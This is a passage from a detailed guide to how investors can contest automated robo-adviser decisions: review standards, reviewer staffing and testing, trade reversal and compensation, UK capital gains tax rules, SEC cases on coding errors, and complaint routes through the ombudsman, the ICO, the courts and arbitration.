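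Sarra also argues that the right to contest a decision under the EU GDPR must amount to more than the right to a human reviewer or to express an opinion, since the GDPR article lists all three. On that reading, a firm must both have a qualified person review the file and respond to the client's grounds for contesting the decision.

### Enough to start a review and enough to overturn a decision

A client needs much less evidence to get a decision reconsidered than to get it changed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call the standard for reconsideration the triggering standard, and evidence meets it by showing a serious possibility of error. To meet their overturn standard, the evidence must be enough to reverse the decision.

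"You've forgotten my pension" meets the triggering standard without any proof, because pensions are common among retired people and omitting one would affect the result. To meet the overturn standard, the reviewer needs to know that the pension exists, how much it pays and that it raises her capacity enough to change her profile. The statement and the phone call establish all three. A pension of £100 a month would also have justified a review, but probably would not have changed the outcome.

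Firms should be careful about enforcing even the lower standard. Article 22C doesn't require evidence of a mistake for human intervention, so a client who writes only "I want a person to look at this" is entitled to a review if the decision falls within the article. The triggering standard is more useful when a firm offers reviews voluntarily, or when someone asks for a second review after losing the first. Firms can also use it to decide when to look beyond one account. For example, if two retired clients have missing pensions in the same month, there is a serious possibility that the form is at fault.

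Deciding when the reviewer should overturn the software's profile is harder. If he may replace it whenever he would have chosen differently, he will change many borderline profiles for no good reason, and another reviewer might change them back. But he will leave some real errors alone if he has to show that the software was plainly wrong. A workable rule is to overturn the profile when a fact was wrong or missing, or a rule was faulty, and correcting it moves the client to a different profile. Where the facts and rules are sound, the reviewer could let the software's profile stand if it is within one point of his own.

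Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a firm to reverse a decision if it follows its own stated principles for making decisions. The simplest is an incorrect value, such as £0 recorded for someone who has an income. If the corrected value would lead to a different decision, the firm can resist reversing it only by questioning the model it relies on.

The second kind is overruling evidence, a fact that the system never considered. The paper gives the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. It proves that considering more evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, but the proof assumes that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of the evidence both with and without the addition. Human reviewers often don't, as the studies of lending and oversight show. The argument still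 supports letting clients submit new facts, provided the firm also checks how its reviewers use them.

Their third kind of evidence applies to machine-learning models and not to a fixed points table. A firm could train ten models on the same data by the same method, changing only choices such as the random starting point. All ten might be equally accurate overall and yet disagree about one client. If seven put her at 30% in shares and three at 60%, then at least three of the ten must be wrong about her, whichever of the two answers is correct. So the chance that a model produced in this way has misjudged her is at least about 30%. Freiesleben and colleagues write the bound as the smaller of two shares:

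θ = min(share of models that decide one way, share that decide the other way)

They want firms to tell people how much such models disagree in their case. However, θ, which measures this disagreement, can't exceed 50%, because it is the smaller of two shares that add up to 100%. Disagreement alone therefore can't show that a decision is more likely wrong than right. They count disagreement as one of the grounds for reversal, but for a portfolio it seems better suited to starting a review than to deciding one.

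Ordinary AI explanations are even weaker evidence that a decision was wrong. LIME, a common technique, estimates how each input affects a model's answer for people similar to the client. It might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval, which most people would find absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict of this sort shows at most that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case, so its answer for her could still be right. An investor also proves little by finding a friend who gave nearly the same answers and got twice the shares, because the two may fall on either side of a cutoff.

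### Testing a decision with changed answers

A client could learn more if allowed to change an answer and see what the software would then decide. Firms already offer a limited version of this when they supply a counterfactual explanation, an account of what would have had to be different for the result to change. The retired client would see at once that something was wrong if the explanation read, "Your target would have stayed at 60% if your income had been at least £1,200 a month."

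But many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the firm chooses which one to give. "Your target would have stayed at 60% if you had needed the money five years later" might be equally accurate but wouldn't help her. Huang and Grote point out that the two sides' interests conflict at this stage, so a firm could select explanations that conceal its mistakes. They propose letting people put their own questions to the model a limited number of times.

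*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) turns the idea into a detailed procedure. A person could ask for access within 30 days of an adverse decision and run up to 50 tests on a separate copy of the system, which would have to be the version that made the decision. If a change that shouldn't matter altered the result substantially, the person would have grounds for an appeal but wouldn't win automatically, and the organisation would have to justify the difference.

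No law yet gives investors this procedure. Freiesleben and colleagues interpret the EU GDPR as a law that may already entitle people to something similar, since the right to understand a decision could include trying out other inputs. Stewart's list of sectors includes credit and insurance but not portfolio management.

A few tests would be enough for the retired client. The results below are invented, but a firm could produce real ones from the stored version of its points table.

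| Test | Capacity | Profile | Target for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as recorded, income £0 | 3 | 3 | 30% |
| Income £500 a month | 4 | 4 | 40% |
| Income £1,500 a month | 7 | 6 | 60% |
| Income £3,000 a month | 9 | 6 | 60% |

The third row shows that the missing pension accounts for the whole change. The fourth shows that a larger pension wouldn't have given her more shares, because her tolerance then sets the limit. If the target had stayed at 30% in every row, the reviewer would know that the rules were at fault or that something else had determined the score.

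The test works only if the form has a box for the fact. If the form asks only about salary, she could enter the pension there to see what happens, but the result would be approximate, since a salary can stop and most pensions don't. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the roles are reversed in such cases, because the person has to explain why the new fact should change the result. The reviewer will then have to judge whether it should.

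Editing a live profile can trigger trades, so a firm needs a separate page for testing, which must calculate a result without placing orders.

A client who wants more shares could game the tests by trying different incomes until the target rose, then claiming to have that income. Loan applicants could do the same at the lender's expense, whereas an investor would mostly harm herself, although the firm would still be managing an unsuitable portfolio. Requiring proof of the changed fact would prevent most of this. Limits on the number of tests mainly keep outsiders from copying a model, and a firm with a simple points table has little to protect. Stewart also worries that organisations could cheat by making a system behave better under test than in real use, as some carmakers did with emissions.

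Many clients wouldn't know what to test. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who knows all about her own habits but can't tell which ones matter. They propose a case worker who knows the system and suggests what to try. In an investment firm, an adviser could do this, ideally one who won't decide the case.

Confirming a client's whole record with them is simpler and may find more mistakes. Huang and Grote recommend this for a mortgage applicant whom a bank rejects because it holds the wrong figure for her debts. A counterfactual would reveal the error to her only if the bank happened to choose one about debts. Their claim that confirming the whole record guarantees that any error will come to light is too optimistic, because the retired client might well confirm an income of £0 if she thought the question was about her salary. Still, a reviewer would need only a few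 minutes to read the record aloud to her, and he could also ask, "Do you have any other money coming in?"

### How many reviewers a firm needs

In its toolkit, the ICO asks for a manageable caseload and enough staff but gives no number for either. In its draft impact assessment, it estimates that reading the new guidance will cost each organisation £111, but it gives no figure for the continuing cost of handling people's requests. A firm therefore has to start with its own assumptions and replace them with the times recorded in its log.

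Suppose a firm receives 1,000 requests a year and each takes 90 minutes, including the phone call and the letter. That comes to 1,500 hours. A full-time reviewer might have 1,200 hours a year for cases after leave, training and meetings, so the firm needs 1,500 ÷ 1,200 = 1.25 reviewers.

It is uncertain how large a firm this implies. Stewart cites two guides to how often people use such rights. Americans dispute entries in their credit files at a rate of about 4% a year, and at that rate a firm with 25,000 clients would receive 1,000 requests a year. Two to five people per 1,000 request copies of their personal data under the GDPR, and at that rate a firm would need between 200,000 and 500,000 clients to receive the same number.

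A team of 1.25 reviewers can just keep up if requests arrive evenly, at about 19 a week. It has no spare time, so the backlog from one busy week never clears. Requests are unlikely to arrive evenly, because clients look at their accounts when markets fall. The table shows what happens after a week with ten times the usual volume, or 192 requests, if requests then return to normal and reviewers take them in order of arrival.

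| Reviewers | Reviews a week | Spare capacity in a normal week | Time to clear the backlog | Wait for the last request of the busy week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 19 | None | Never | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 31 | 12 | 14 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 3 | 46 | 27 | 5 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 4 | 62 | 42 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |

Two reviewers finish 30.5 requests a week, so the firm carries over about 162 of the 192 requests from the busy week. Because 19 new requests arrive each week after that, the backlog shrinks by only 11.5 a week and takes about 14 weeks to clear. The last client from the busy week waits just over five weeks, which breaks the one-month limit.

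Two reviewers are therefore enough for an ordinary year but too few for a bad month. Four permanent reviewers would be enough for both, but they would have no case for more than two-thirds of their reviewing time. Keeping two reviewers and training two people from other jobs as reserves is cheaper. If the reserves join for the four weeks after the busy one, all four reviewers can finish the backlog in that time.

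The reserves shouldn't be portfolio managers, who will be busiest in a falling market. Advisers or complaints staff are better if they already have the authority and training. Someone who first sees the points table on the day of a crash will either work slowly or approve whatever the software did.

Triage changes who waits but doesn't reduce the amount of work. The 90-minute average might come from a mix of 60% simple corrections that take half an hour each and 40% harder cases that take three hours each. In the busy week, about 115 of the 192 requests would be simple. After dealing with urgent trades, two reviewers could finish these in just over a week. The other 77 would take them another five weeks, even if no new requests came in, so the firm would still have to call on its reserves.

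Some of the harder cases may share a cause. If 50 clients object after the committee changes a model, or after a faulty rule lowers their profiles, one person can investigate the cause for all of them. The ICO describes human intervention as a case-by-case review, so someone must still apply the finding to each client's facts, which might take 20 minutes per case instead of three hours.

These calculations assume the busy period lasts only a week. Markets can fall for months, and the controls that automatically send large trades to a reviewer will create more work at the same time. A firm should decide in advance what it will do if the queue grows past four weeks. The safest choice is probably to stop the software from making large allocation changes until the reviewers catch up, while letting routine rebalancing and withdrawals continue.

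### Measuring how good the reviews are

A firm that clears its queue on time may still be reviewing badly, and clients can't tell from the overturn rate alone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contested decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 70% of them but also reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones. The reviewer overturns 70 + 45 = 115 decisions, a rate of 11.5%, which doesn't show that 30 wrong decisions were left in place and 45 correct ones were reversed.

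Someone who reversed 115 decisions at random would have the same overturn rate, but on average would correct about 12 of the 100 errors and reverse about 103 sound decisions. That would leave about 192 clients with a wrong result, compared with 75 after the first reviewer and 100 with no review.

The rate at which reviewers change decisions is still a useful warning sign, though it doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. In its draft, the ICO asks firms to monitor the results of reviews, because frequent changes may mean that the automated system has a fault. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO advised firms in 2019 to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had assessed its output, because their decisions might then count as solely automated.

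To test whether reviewers catch errors, the firm needs cases where it already knows the answer. It can take old files, plant an error in some of them and mix them all with the reviewers' ordinary work. One file might show a pension on a bank statement but omit it from the client's profile. Another might have the wrong year of birth, and a third might contain accurate facts but an incorrect score from the points table. The reviewers should know that such tests take place but not which files are involved. A colleague has to play the client, because a good reviewer will phone the client, and the firm must block any resulting trade.

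The nearest official support for this is in the ICO's toolkit, which lists "mystery shopping" exercises as an option. These give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The toolkit doesn't specify how many to run.

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate more precisely by planting more errors. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the firm's best estimate of their catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. A team that catches 35 of 50 this year and 38 of 50 next year therefore hasn't clearly improved. If reviewers catch 140 of 200, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%.

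The firm must also include files in which the original decision was sound, or a reviewer could get full marks by reversing everything. It needs more of these than faulty ones. In the example, where a tenth of contested decisions are wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of them, he does more harm than good if he reverses over 7.8% of the sound decisions. If he wrongly reverses two of 50 sound decisions in the test, the interval for his true rate runs from about 1% to 13%, so he could be helping or harming clients. If he wrongly reverses eight of 200, the interval is about 2% to 8%, which is just enough to suggest that he helps.

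At 90 minutes each, reviewing 50 faulty files and 200 sound ones would take 375 hours, a quarter of the time the firm spends on real requests in a year. A small firm could spread the test over two or three years and judge the team as a whole, since no single reviewer would see enough files for a reliable individual score. It could also ask a second reviewer to repeat one real case in ten without seeing the first result. That would take 150 hours a year and show how often two reviewers disagree, but not which of them is right.

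Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. If nobody at the firm had realised that the form ignored pensions, no test file would have included that mistake. The firm should therefore build new tests from mistakes that clients have reported, starting with the one the retired client reported. It should also send the same files to some of its reserve staff, because they have the least practice and will handle most of the extra cases after a market fall.

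When one reviewer does much worse than the rest, the firm needs to recheck his past decisions as well as retrain him. The ICO's toolkit expects firms to be able to review decisions again if, for example, a single reviewer has gone wrong. A reviewer who handled 500 requests last year and caught only a third of the planted errors has probably told some clients that a mistaken decision was right. Those clients are unlikely to ask again, so the firm would have to reopen their files itself.

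## Reversing trades and compensating the client

On 11 March the reviewer decides that the retired client should have kept her profile of 6 and her 60% in shares. The firm can change the profile back in seconds, but it can't cancel the sale of 2 March. Shares traded in London normally settle two working days after the trade, when the buyer receives the shares and the seller receives the money. Her sale settled on 4 March, the day she objected. The buyers did nothing wrong and don't have to return the shares. Even before settlement, a trade binds both sides, and exchanges cancel trades only in narrow cases such as an obviously mistaken price.

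The firm can reverse a trade only by making a second one at a new price. The second trade may have its own costs, and the first may already have created a tax bill.

### Choosing a remedy

The firm can buy the shares back, pay the client the difference, or correct her profile for future trades without reversing past ones or compensating her for them. To choose, it should compare her account with what the account would have been without the error.

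Suppose shares have risen by 5% and bond prices haven't changed by the time the firm acts. The shares it sold for £30,000 now cost £31,500, but the bonds it bought with the proceeds are still worth £30,000. The table shows her account under each remedy.

| Remedy | Shares | Bonds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 60% target and rebalance at today's prices | £60,900 | £40,600 | £101,500 |
| Buy back the same shares with her own money | £63,000 | £38,500 | £101,500 |
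| Pay her £1,500 and leave the portfolio alone | £31,500 | £71,500 | £103,000 |
| Buy back the same shares and pay her £1,500 | £63,000 | £40,000 | £103,000 |
| No error on 2 March | £63,000 | £40,000 | £103,000 |

Only the fourth remedy gives her the account she would have had. The first is easiest for the firm, because the software applies it as soon as someone corrects the profile. Her account would then show 60% in shares again, and she might not notice that she was £1,500 short.

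The comparison has to cover the whole account. If bonds had risen by 2%, the extra £30,000 of bonds would have earned her £600, and her loss would be £900. Her loss also depends on the profile she should have had. With a correct profile of 5 and a target of 50%, the firm would still have sold £10,000 of shares on 2 March. The error would then have affected only £20,000, and a 5% rise in the shares would have cost her £1,000.

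Paying the client the difference without buying anything back makes sense when the lower target has since become right for her. In an earlier example, a client agreed on 5 March to buy a flat within a year, so she needed fewer shares from that day. If shares had risen by 1% by 5 March, the mistake cost her £300. Any rise after that date doesn't count, because she would have sold by then anyway.

American regulators accepted a more elaborate version of this comparison in a case against AXA Rosenberg, an institutional money manager whose investment software contained a coding error. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm hired economists at Cornerstone Research to measure the harm. For each month, they estimated how much extra risk the error had added to an account and how that risk had affected its return. They then applied the result to the money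 in the account and assumed that the client would have kept the difference invested, so £1,000 lost in one month becomes £1,020 if the account returns 2% in the next.

### Tax on the sale and the 30-day rule

The client's £8,000 gain falls in the British tax year 2025–26, which ended on 5 April 2026. Whether she owes tax on it depends largely on when the firm buys the shares back.

HMRC's *HS284 Shares and Capital Gains Tax (2026)*, a helpsheet from the British tax authority, sets out the order in which sellers match the shares they sell with shares they bought. Shares bought on the day of the sale come first, then shares bought in the next 30 days, and then the seller's existing holding, in which every share has the same average cost. The 30-day step, known as the "bed and breakfasting" rule, can help someone who never wanted to realise a gain, although Quilter's *Capital Gains Tax* (2026)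 explains that its purpose is to stop people from selling shares one day and buying them back the next just to realise a gain or loss for tax.

If the firm buys back all the client's shares by 1 April, she subtracts the £31,500 repurchase price from the £30,000 sale proceeds, which gives a loss of £1,500 that she can set against other gains. The shares keep their original cost of £22,000, so the £8,000 gain is deferred until she sells them for good.

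If the firm buys them back on 2 April or later, as it might if it took the full month allowed for human intervention, the £8,000 gain stands. The tax-free allowance is £3,000 for both 2025–26 and 2026–27, according to the government's *Capital Gains Tax rates and allowances*, which leaves £5,000 to tax if she has no other gains. Which?, a consumer organisation, gives the rates since 30 October 2024 as 18% for basic-rate taxpayers and 24% for higher-rate taxpayers. She would owe £900 at 18%, or £1,200 at 24%. The higher rate is possible despite her modest pension, because she may have earned a full salary for most of the year in which she retired. According to Thompson and Clark (2026) in *UK Autumn Budget 2026*, the October 2026 Budget left the rates unchanged, so the figures would be the same for a sale in 2026–27.

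Even a firm that buys by 1 April can lose part of the benefit if it buys back too few shares. In an HMRC example, Mr Schneider sells 4,000 shares for £6,000 and buys 500 back 12 days later for £850. He matches 500 of the shares he sold with the repurchase, making a loss of £100 on them, and matches the other 3,500 with his old holding. With only the £30,000 from the sale, the retired client's firm could buy back about 95% of her shares, so it should add the missing £1,500 before it buys.

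The firm must also buy the same shares. HMRC treats units in a fund like shares in a company, so a robo-adviser can use the rule, but a similar fund from another provider won't match. If the investment committee has replaced one of the client's funds since the sale, software that buys the current model portfolio would buy the wrong fund, so staff may need to place the order by hand. The client must also be resident in the UK for tax purposes when the firm buys, so the rule may not apply to someone who has retired to Spain.

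The American wash-sale rule, by contrast, disallows a loss when the seller buys "substantially identical" stock within 30 days, as the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) notes. An American client therefore couldn't use it to undo a gain.

If the firm misses the date, it is harder to say how much of the £1,200 it should pay. After a late repurchase, the client's new shares have a cost of £31,500 instead of £22,000, so her gain will be smaller when she eventually sells. For an investor who would have paid 24% on that gain next year, the error mainly brought the tax forward. The retired client, however, needs only about £2,400 a year from the account. Selling that amount of her old shares would have produced a gain of roughly £640, far below the yearly allowance. She could have kept selling small amounts without paying any capital gains tax, so nearly all of the £1,200 is a real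 loss to her.

The firm can't work out the client's tax bill from its own records, because she may have used her allowance on a sale elsewhere. It should ask for her tax calculation, and it can agree in March to pay the bill even though it isn't due until 31 January 2027.

### When the mistake makes money

Now suppose shares have fallen by 5%. Without the error, she would have £57,000 in shares and £40,000 in bonds. She instead has £98,500, which is £1,500 more. The firm can buy back the same shares for £28,500 and leave the remaining £1,500 in her account.

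Under the comparison rule, the firm owes her nothing for the change in price, but it shouldn't take the £1,500 either. Redress compensates clients for losses and doesn't entitle the firm to their gains. Also, a firm that paid for clients' losses and collected their gains would break even on its mistakes over time, so it would have little reason to add a pension question to its form.

Tax may reduce the client's gain. If the firm buys back by 1 April, she has a taxable gain of £1,500, which her allowance covers. If it buys back later, her taxable gain is the full £8,000, and the £1,200 of tax takes most of the £1,500 she gained from the fall in price. She could have a claim for the tax if it exceeded that £1,500. If one error caused several trades in her account, the firm should likewise add up the gains and losses from all of them.

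A calculation of redress has to use prices that nobody knew on 2 March. The reviewer ignored those prices when he judged the decision, but using them here is fair because the client's loss depends on what happened afterwards. Hindsight does distort the result if it affects which portfolio is used for comparison. This must be the portfolio that the correct profile would have produced. If technology shares had risen by 20%, the client couldn't claim that she would have put everything into them. The firm might also be tempted to use hindsight, because after a rise in shares it would save £500 by deciding that her correct profile was 5 and not 6, but in this case the reviewer had already written down a 6.

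The client could also use hindsight to choose when to object. Suppose she noticed the missing pension in March but said nothing until shares had risen by 20% in the autumn. She would be asking the firm to pay for a rise she had waited to see, while a fall would have cost her nothing. The firm could reasonably end the calculation soon after she knew about the mistake and could have reported it. A client who had no way of knowing should get the full amount. In this case, her letter of 4 March avoids the dispute because she asked for the right mix of investments before she knew which way prices would move.

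### The price of an unconditional right to cancel

Letting clients cancel any automated trade within 28 days at the original price, without showing that anyone had made a mistake, would be simpler but expensive. It would give them a free option, which is a right to trade at a fixed price that they can use or ignore. The retired client would let the sale stand if shares fell, but if they rose by 5%, she would cancel it and get back £31,500 of shares for £30,000.

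A standard approximation gives the value of an option to trade at today's price:

value ≈ 0.4 × amount × yearly volatility × √(time in years)

With volatility of 15% and 28 days to decide, the option on £30,000 of shares is worth 0.4 × £30,000 × 15% × √(28/365), or about £500. The terms after 0.4 give the size of a typical price move over 28 days, about £1,250. The client gains from rises and loses nothing on falls, so if price changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, her average benefit is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, of a typical move. The approximation ignores interest and dividends, which matter little over four weeks.

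At a fee of 0.25%, the firm earns £250 a year from her £100,000 account. The right to cancel one large trade would cost it £500, or two years' fees, which it would have to recover from all its clients. Clients who watched prices closely would gain most. If the period were shortened to seven days, the right would still be worth about £250, a full year's fees.

Consumers generally can't use cooling-off rights to reverse trades. British and EU rules normally give people 14 days to cancel a financial service they bought at a distance, such as online, but they exclude services whose price depends on market movements the firm can't control. The client can still end her mandate and take her money elsewhere, but she does so at current market prices.

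A veto during a notice period doesn't create the same problem, because the firm hasn't yet traded and the client has no old price to go back to. A review doesn't create it either, because she can recover money only if there was an error. After an error, though, the firm is in much the same position as if it had sold her the option, because it pays if shares rise and collects nothing if they fall. On average, a £30,000 mistake costs the firm about £500 if it stays uncorrected for 28 days and about £250 if the firm corrects it within a week. A firm that is likely to be at fault therefore has a financial reason to review quickly.

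### Errors in three American cases

Most investment software applies the same code to many accounts, so an error that one client finds has often affected others. Three settled SEC cases show how firms found such errors and what they paid. AXA Rosenberg and Betterment settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

| Case | Harm to clients | Penalty | Who found the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
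| AXA Rosenberg, 2011 | $216.8 million across 608 of 1,421 portfolios | $25 million | An employee testing a new version of the software |
| Betterment, 2023 | About $4 million in lost tax benefits across more than 25,000 accounts | $9 million, to be shared among affected clients | A client and an outside adviser found the two coding errors |
| Two Sigma, 2025 | $165 million, which the firm repaid | $90 million | Employees who noticed weaknesses in how the firm controlled its models |

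AXA Rosenberg's software had one part that measured risk and another, the optimiser, that built portfolios. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new version of the risk part. It sent some figures to the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages, and the code failed to convert them to the same scale. A 5% risk written as 0.05, for example, would be treated as a hundred times smaller than one written as 5. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as those of a single industry.

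Clients complained that their portfolios were doing badly and were too concentrated in certain industries, problems that the coding error had partly caused. The complaints led a London team to start testing the model by early 2009. An employee in California found the error in June, while the London team was still testing. According to the SEC (2011), the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told staff to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately. When clients asked about their results that summer, the firm cited market volatility and did not mention the error. The firm finished correcting the code in November 2009 but told clients only in April 2010, after learning that SEC examiners were coming.

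An appeal from a single client would probably have failed, because a reviewer would have found that the client's portfolio matched the optimiser's output, much as the sale of 2 March matched the retired client's profile. But several clients had complained about the same symptom, and the firm could have told them about the error months earlier if it had investigated the pattern honestly. These clients were institutions with professional consultants, who are better placed than most retail clients to notice too much exposure to an industry.

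The clients eventually recovered the full $217 million. The SEC (2012) described the cases against the firm and Rosenberg as its first over errors in a quantitative investment model. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. AXA Rosenberg also agreed to pay $65 million to settle an investor lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011).

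The Betterment case is closer to the retired client's, because the clients were individuals and simple questions exposed both coding errors. One error switched off tax-loss selling for more than 600 joint trust accounts whose owners had switched it on. A client asked about it in June 2018, and Betterment fixed the code soon afterwards. It told none of the other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that the error hadn't harmed them. The second error affected at least 150 accounts from April 2016 and was discovered in January 2019, when an outside adviser who used the platform inquired. Betterment told clients that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, although it knew the error had lasted nearly three years. It paid about $28,600 in credits, all for 2018, and some clients affected that year got nothing.

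The two errors cost at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million in tax benefits, or roughly $1,600 each, which is enough to justify a complaint by a client who knows about the loss. The clients who asked the right questions helped the firm, but it mistakenly treated the answers as relevant to only a few accounts.

Most of the 25,000 affected accounts had a different problem, which an appeal would rarely have revealed. In January 2016 Betterment began to check each account for tax losses every other trading day instead of daily, but it continued to promise daily checks in some of its marketing. The change cost clients about $1.9 million, or around $76 each on average. To appeal, a client would have had to notice that a sale hadn't happened, work out that daily checks would have triggered it, and decide that $76 was worth the trouble. Betterment (2023) said that the issues in the settlement involved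 less than 1% of all the losses it had harvested for clients. This may well be true, but it describes the service as a whole and is little comfort to someone whose account the software never checked.

Clients had the least chance of finding the problem at Two Sigma, a large investment manager that relies on computer models. By March 2019, staff had recognised that weak controls left some models open to changes that could hurt clients' returns, but the firm didn't deal with the weaknesses until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Clients could see their returns but not the model settings that produced them, so they couldn't have told a month hurt by the changes from any other disappointing month. A reviewer with access only to the client's file would have had nothing to compare the returns with.

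### Finding the other clients

The firm should therefore correct the retired client's account and search its records for other clients whose pensions were missed. If the form has no place for a pension, the firm needs to find everyone who recorded a retirement while that version was in use and whose risk profile then fell, including people who have not complained or have since closed their accounts. Staff can then ask each of them about other income and recalculate the profile.

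British complaint-handling rules are similar. They require firms to look for the root causes of complaints, and firms that find a recurring problem should consider customers who may have lost out but haven't complained.

Suppose the search finds 20 clients whose profiles were too low because of missing pensions. Twelve sold shares before prices rose and lost £1,000 each, while eight sold before a fall and gained £1,500 each. The firm owes the twelve a total of £12,000. It can't offset this against the £12,000 the other eight gained, because one client's gain doesn't compensate another. It also has to correct the profiles of the eight who gained, since the same low profile could cost them money when prices next rise.

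The firm can find other affected clients only if it has kept the right records. When SEC staff asked Betterment which clients had switched on tax-loss selling at certain times, the firm couldn't provide the information for March 2016 to October 2017. A robo-adviser that overwrites old questionnaire answers will have the same difficulty, because once a client corrects her income, its records will no longer show the wrong figure. The firm needs stored answers and dated versions of the points table to search for other cases, just as a reviewer needs them to examine one.

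AXA Rosenberg's settlement provides a timetable for compensating clients without waiting for them to ask. The firm had 30 days to give SEC staff a list of every affected client, the amount due to each and the method of calculation, and 60 days to pay. Within 90 days it had to account for each payment and describe its efforts to trace anyone it couldn't reach. It couldn't deduct the cost of professional help from clients' money, and any sum it was unable to pay out went to the SEC, so the firm didn't keep money owed to clients it couldn't find.

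The firm should pay the other clients without making them apply for a review. Its message to each client should state what information it left out, her old and corrected profiles, the trades that followed and the amount it proposes to pay, so that she can check the figures and ask for a human review if they look wrong. If the message only invited clients to "contact us if you think you may have been affected", most of them would have to discover the missing pension for themselves.

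## Taking the dispute outside the firm

Suppose instead that the firm tells the retired client on 11 March that 30% in shares is right for someone with no salary, or never replies. If shares have risen by 5% and the firm doesn't buy hers back in time, she loses up to £2,700 (£1,500 in missed gains and £1,200 in tax). That is worth pursuing but too little to pay a lawyer for. In Britain her best route is usually the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free body that Parliament set up to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers.

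### From complaint to ombudsman

The client's letter of 4 March asked the firm to record a complaint as well as review the decision. Under the FCA's complaint rules, the firm has eight weeks, until 29 April, to send a final response. If it misses that date, she can go to the ombudsman without waiting for the response. Once the firm sends a final response, she has six months to refer the case to the ombudsman.

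In its final response, the firm must tell her that she can go to the ombudsman and how long she has. The reviewer's letter may leave this out because it responds to her request for a review, not to her complaint. If the letter only confirms the decision, the six months haven't started, and she should ask the firm for a final response to her complaint. The outer limit is six years from the event or, if later, three years from when she should have known she had grounds to complain.

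An investigator at the ombudsman service first gives an opinion on the case. If either side disagrees, an ombudsman makes a final decision, which binds the firm if the client accepts it. Companies and trusts that have no right to human intervention can also use the service if they are small enough.

According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, its maximum award rose to £455,000 on 1 April 2026 for complaints about something a firm did on or after 1 April 2019. For earlier events it is £205,000. The retired client's claim is far below either limit, but someone who lost £600,000 on a large portfolio could not accept £455,000 and sue for the rest, because the Court of Appeal held in *Clark v In Focus* (2014) that accepting an award ends the claim.

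The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, taking into account the law, the FCA's rules and good industry practice. The client has to show that the firm had wrong information about her finances and that this led to the sale, but she doesn't have to explain how the software works. Her pension statement and the recorded income of £0 are most of the evidence she needs.

The firm's best defence is that she gave it the £0 figure herself. Under the suitability rules, a firm can rely on what a client tells it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. Few people retire with no income, so a form that accepts £0 from a newly retired client without a further question is hard to defend. Her case would be weaker if the form had asked about pensions and she had ticked "none".

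In July 2025 the Treasury proposed that the ombudsman should treat a firm as having acted fairly if it had complied with the relevant FCA rules, and that most complaints must arrive within ten years of the event. Changing the test requires legislation. The new test would do little harm to the retired client, who says the firm broke the suitability rules, but more to a client whose firm followed every rule and still treated her badly. Some awards are already smaller because, for complaints that reach it from January 2026, the ombudsman normally adds interest at the Bank of England's base rate plus one percentage point instead of 8%.

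### Complaints about data

A client can make a data protection complaint about a firm's refusal to review a decision, and the ombudsman can consider the refusal as part of a wider complaint. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* requires businesses to have a process for data protection complaints from 19 June 2026, as ICO (2026) reminded them in May. A firm must make it easy to complain (for example, with an electronic form), acknowledge the complaint within 30 days, look into it without undue delay and tell the person the outcome.

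The retired client complained in March, before the duty began. If the firm still hasn't given her a human reviewer by the summer, she can send a new complaint, which the duty will cover. She needs to state only that software made a significant decision about her on 2 March, that she asked for human intervention on 4 March and that nobody with authority has looked at the case.

If that fails, she can go to the ICO. It can demand information from the firm and order it to comply, but it can't award compensation, and it won't decide whether 30% in shares suited her. A court can order the firm to comply with her data protection rights and can award damages. To recover the £1,500 in court, she would have to show that a proper review would have restored her shares. That would mean proving most of the suitability case again, and also proving that the decision was solely automated and significant.

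The data protection route is more useful for getting evidence. A client can request a copy of her personal data, which the firm should normally provide free and within a month. The copy should include her stored answers and risk score. She should request it early, because the records will also help her before the ombudsman or a judge.

### Suing in England

In England and Wales, a claim for £2,700 falls within the small claims track, which generally covers claims up to £10,000. The client can represent herself, and if she loses she will seldom have to pay the firm's lawyers. She has to prove on the balance of probabilities that the firm broke a suitability rule or its contract, that this caused the sale and that she lost money as a result.

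In a small claim, each side normally supplies only the documents it relies on, so the court may not see the firm's points table unless the judge orders the firm to produce it. In a large commercial case, the parties have to disclose far more and experts can test the software, but that sort of evidence could easily cost more than the retired client's whole account.

### Arbitration in the United States

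An American investor with a complaint against a broker can usually take it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees brokers. Its members must arbitrate if a customer asks. Many robo-advisers, however, are investment advisers, which register with the SEC or a state and don't belong to FINRA. FINRA will hear a case against such an adviser only if both sides agree to use it after the dispute arises.

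Robo-advisers often have a sister company that is a broker and a FINRA member. Bringing a complaint like the retired client's against that company probably won't work, because the adviser produced the risk profile behind the order and the broker carried out the order as instructed.

In a 2023 report to Congress, SEC staff estimated that about 61% of SEC-registered advisers serving retail investors had mandatory arbitration clauses in their client contracts. These clauses often name a private provider such as the American Arbitration Association or JAMS. Before signing, a client should check which provider hears disputes, who pays its fees, where hearings take place and whether she can still use a small claims court.

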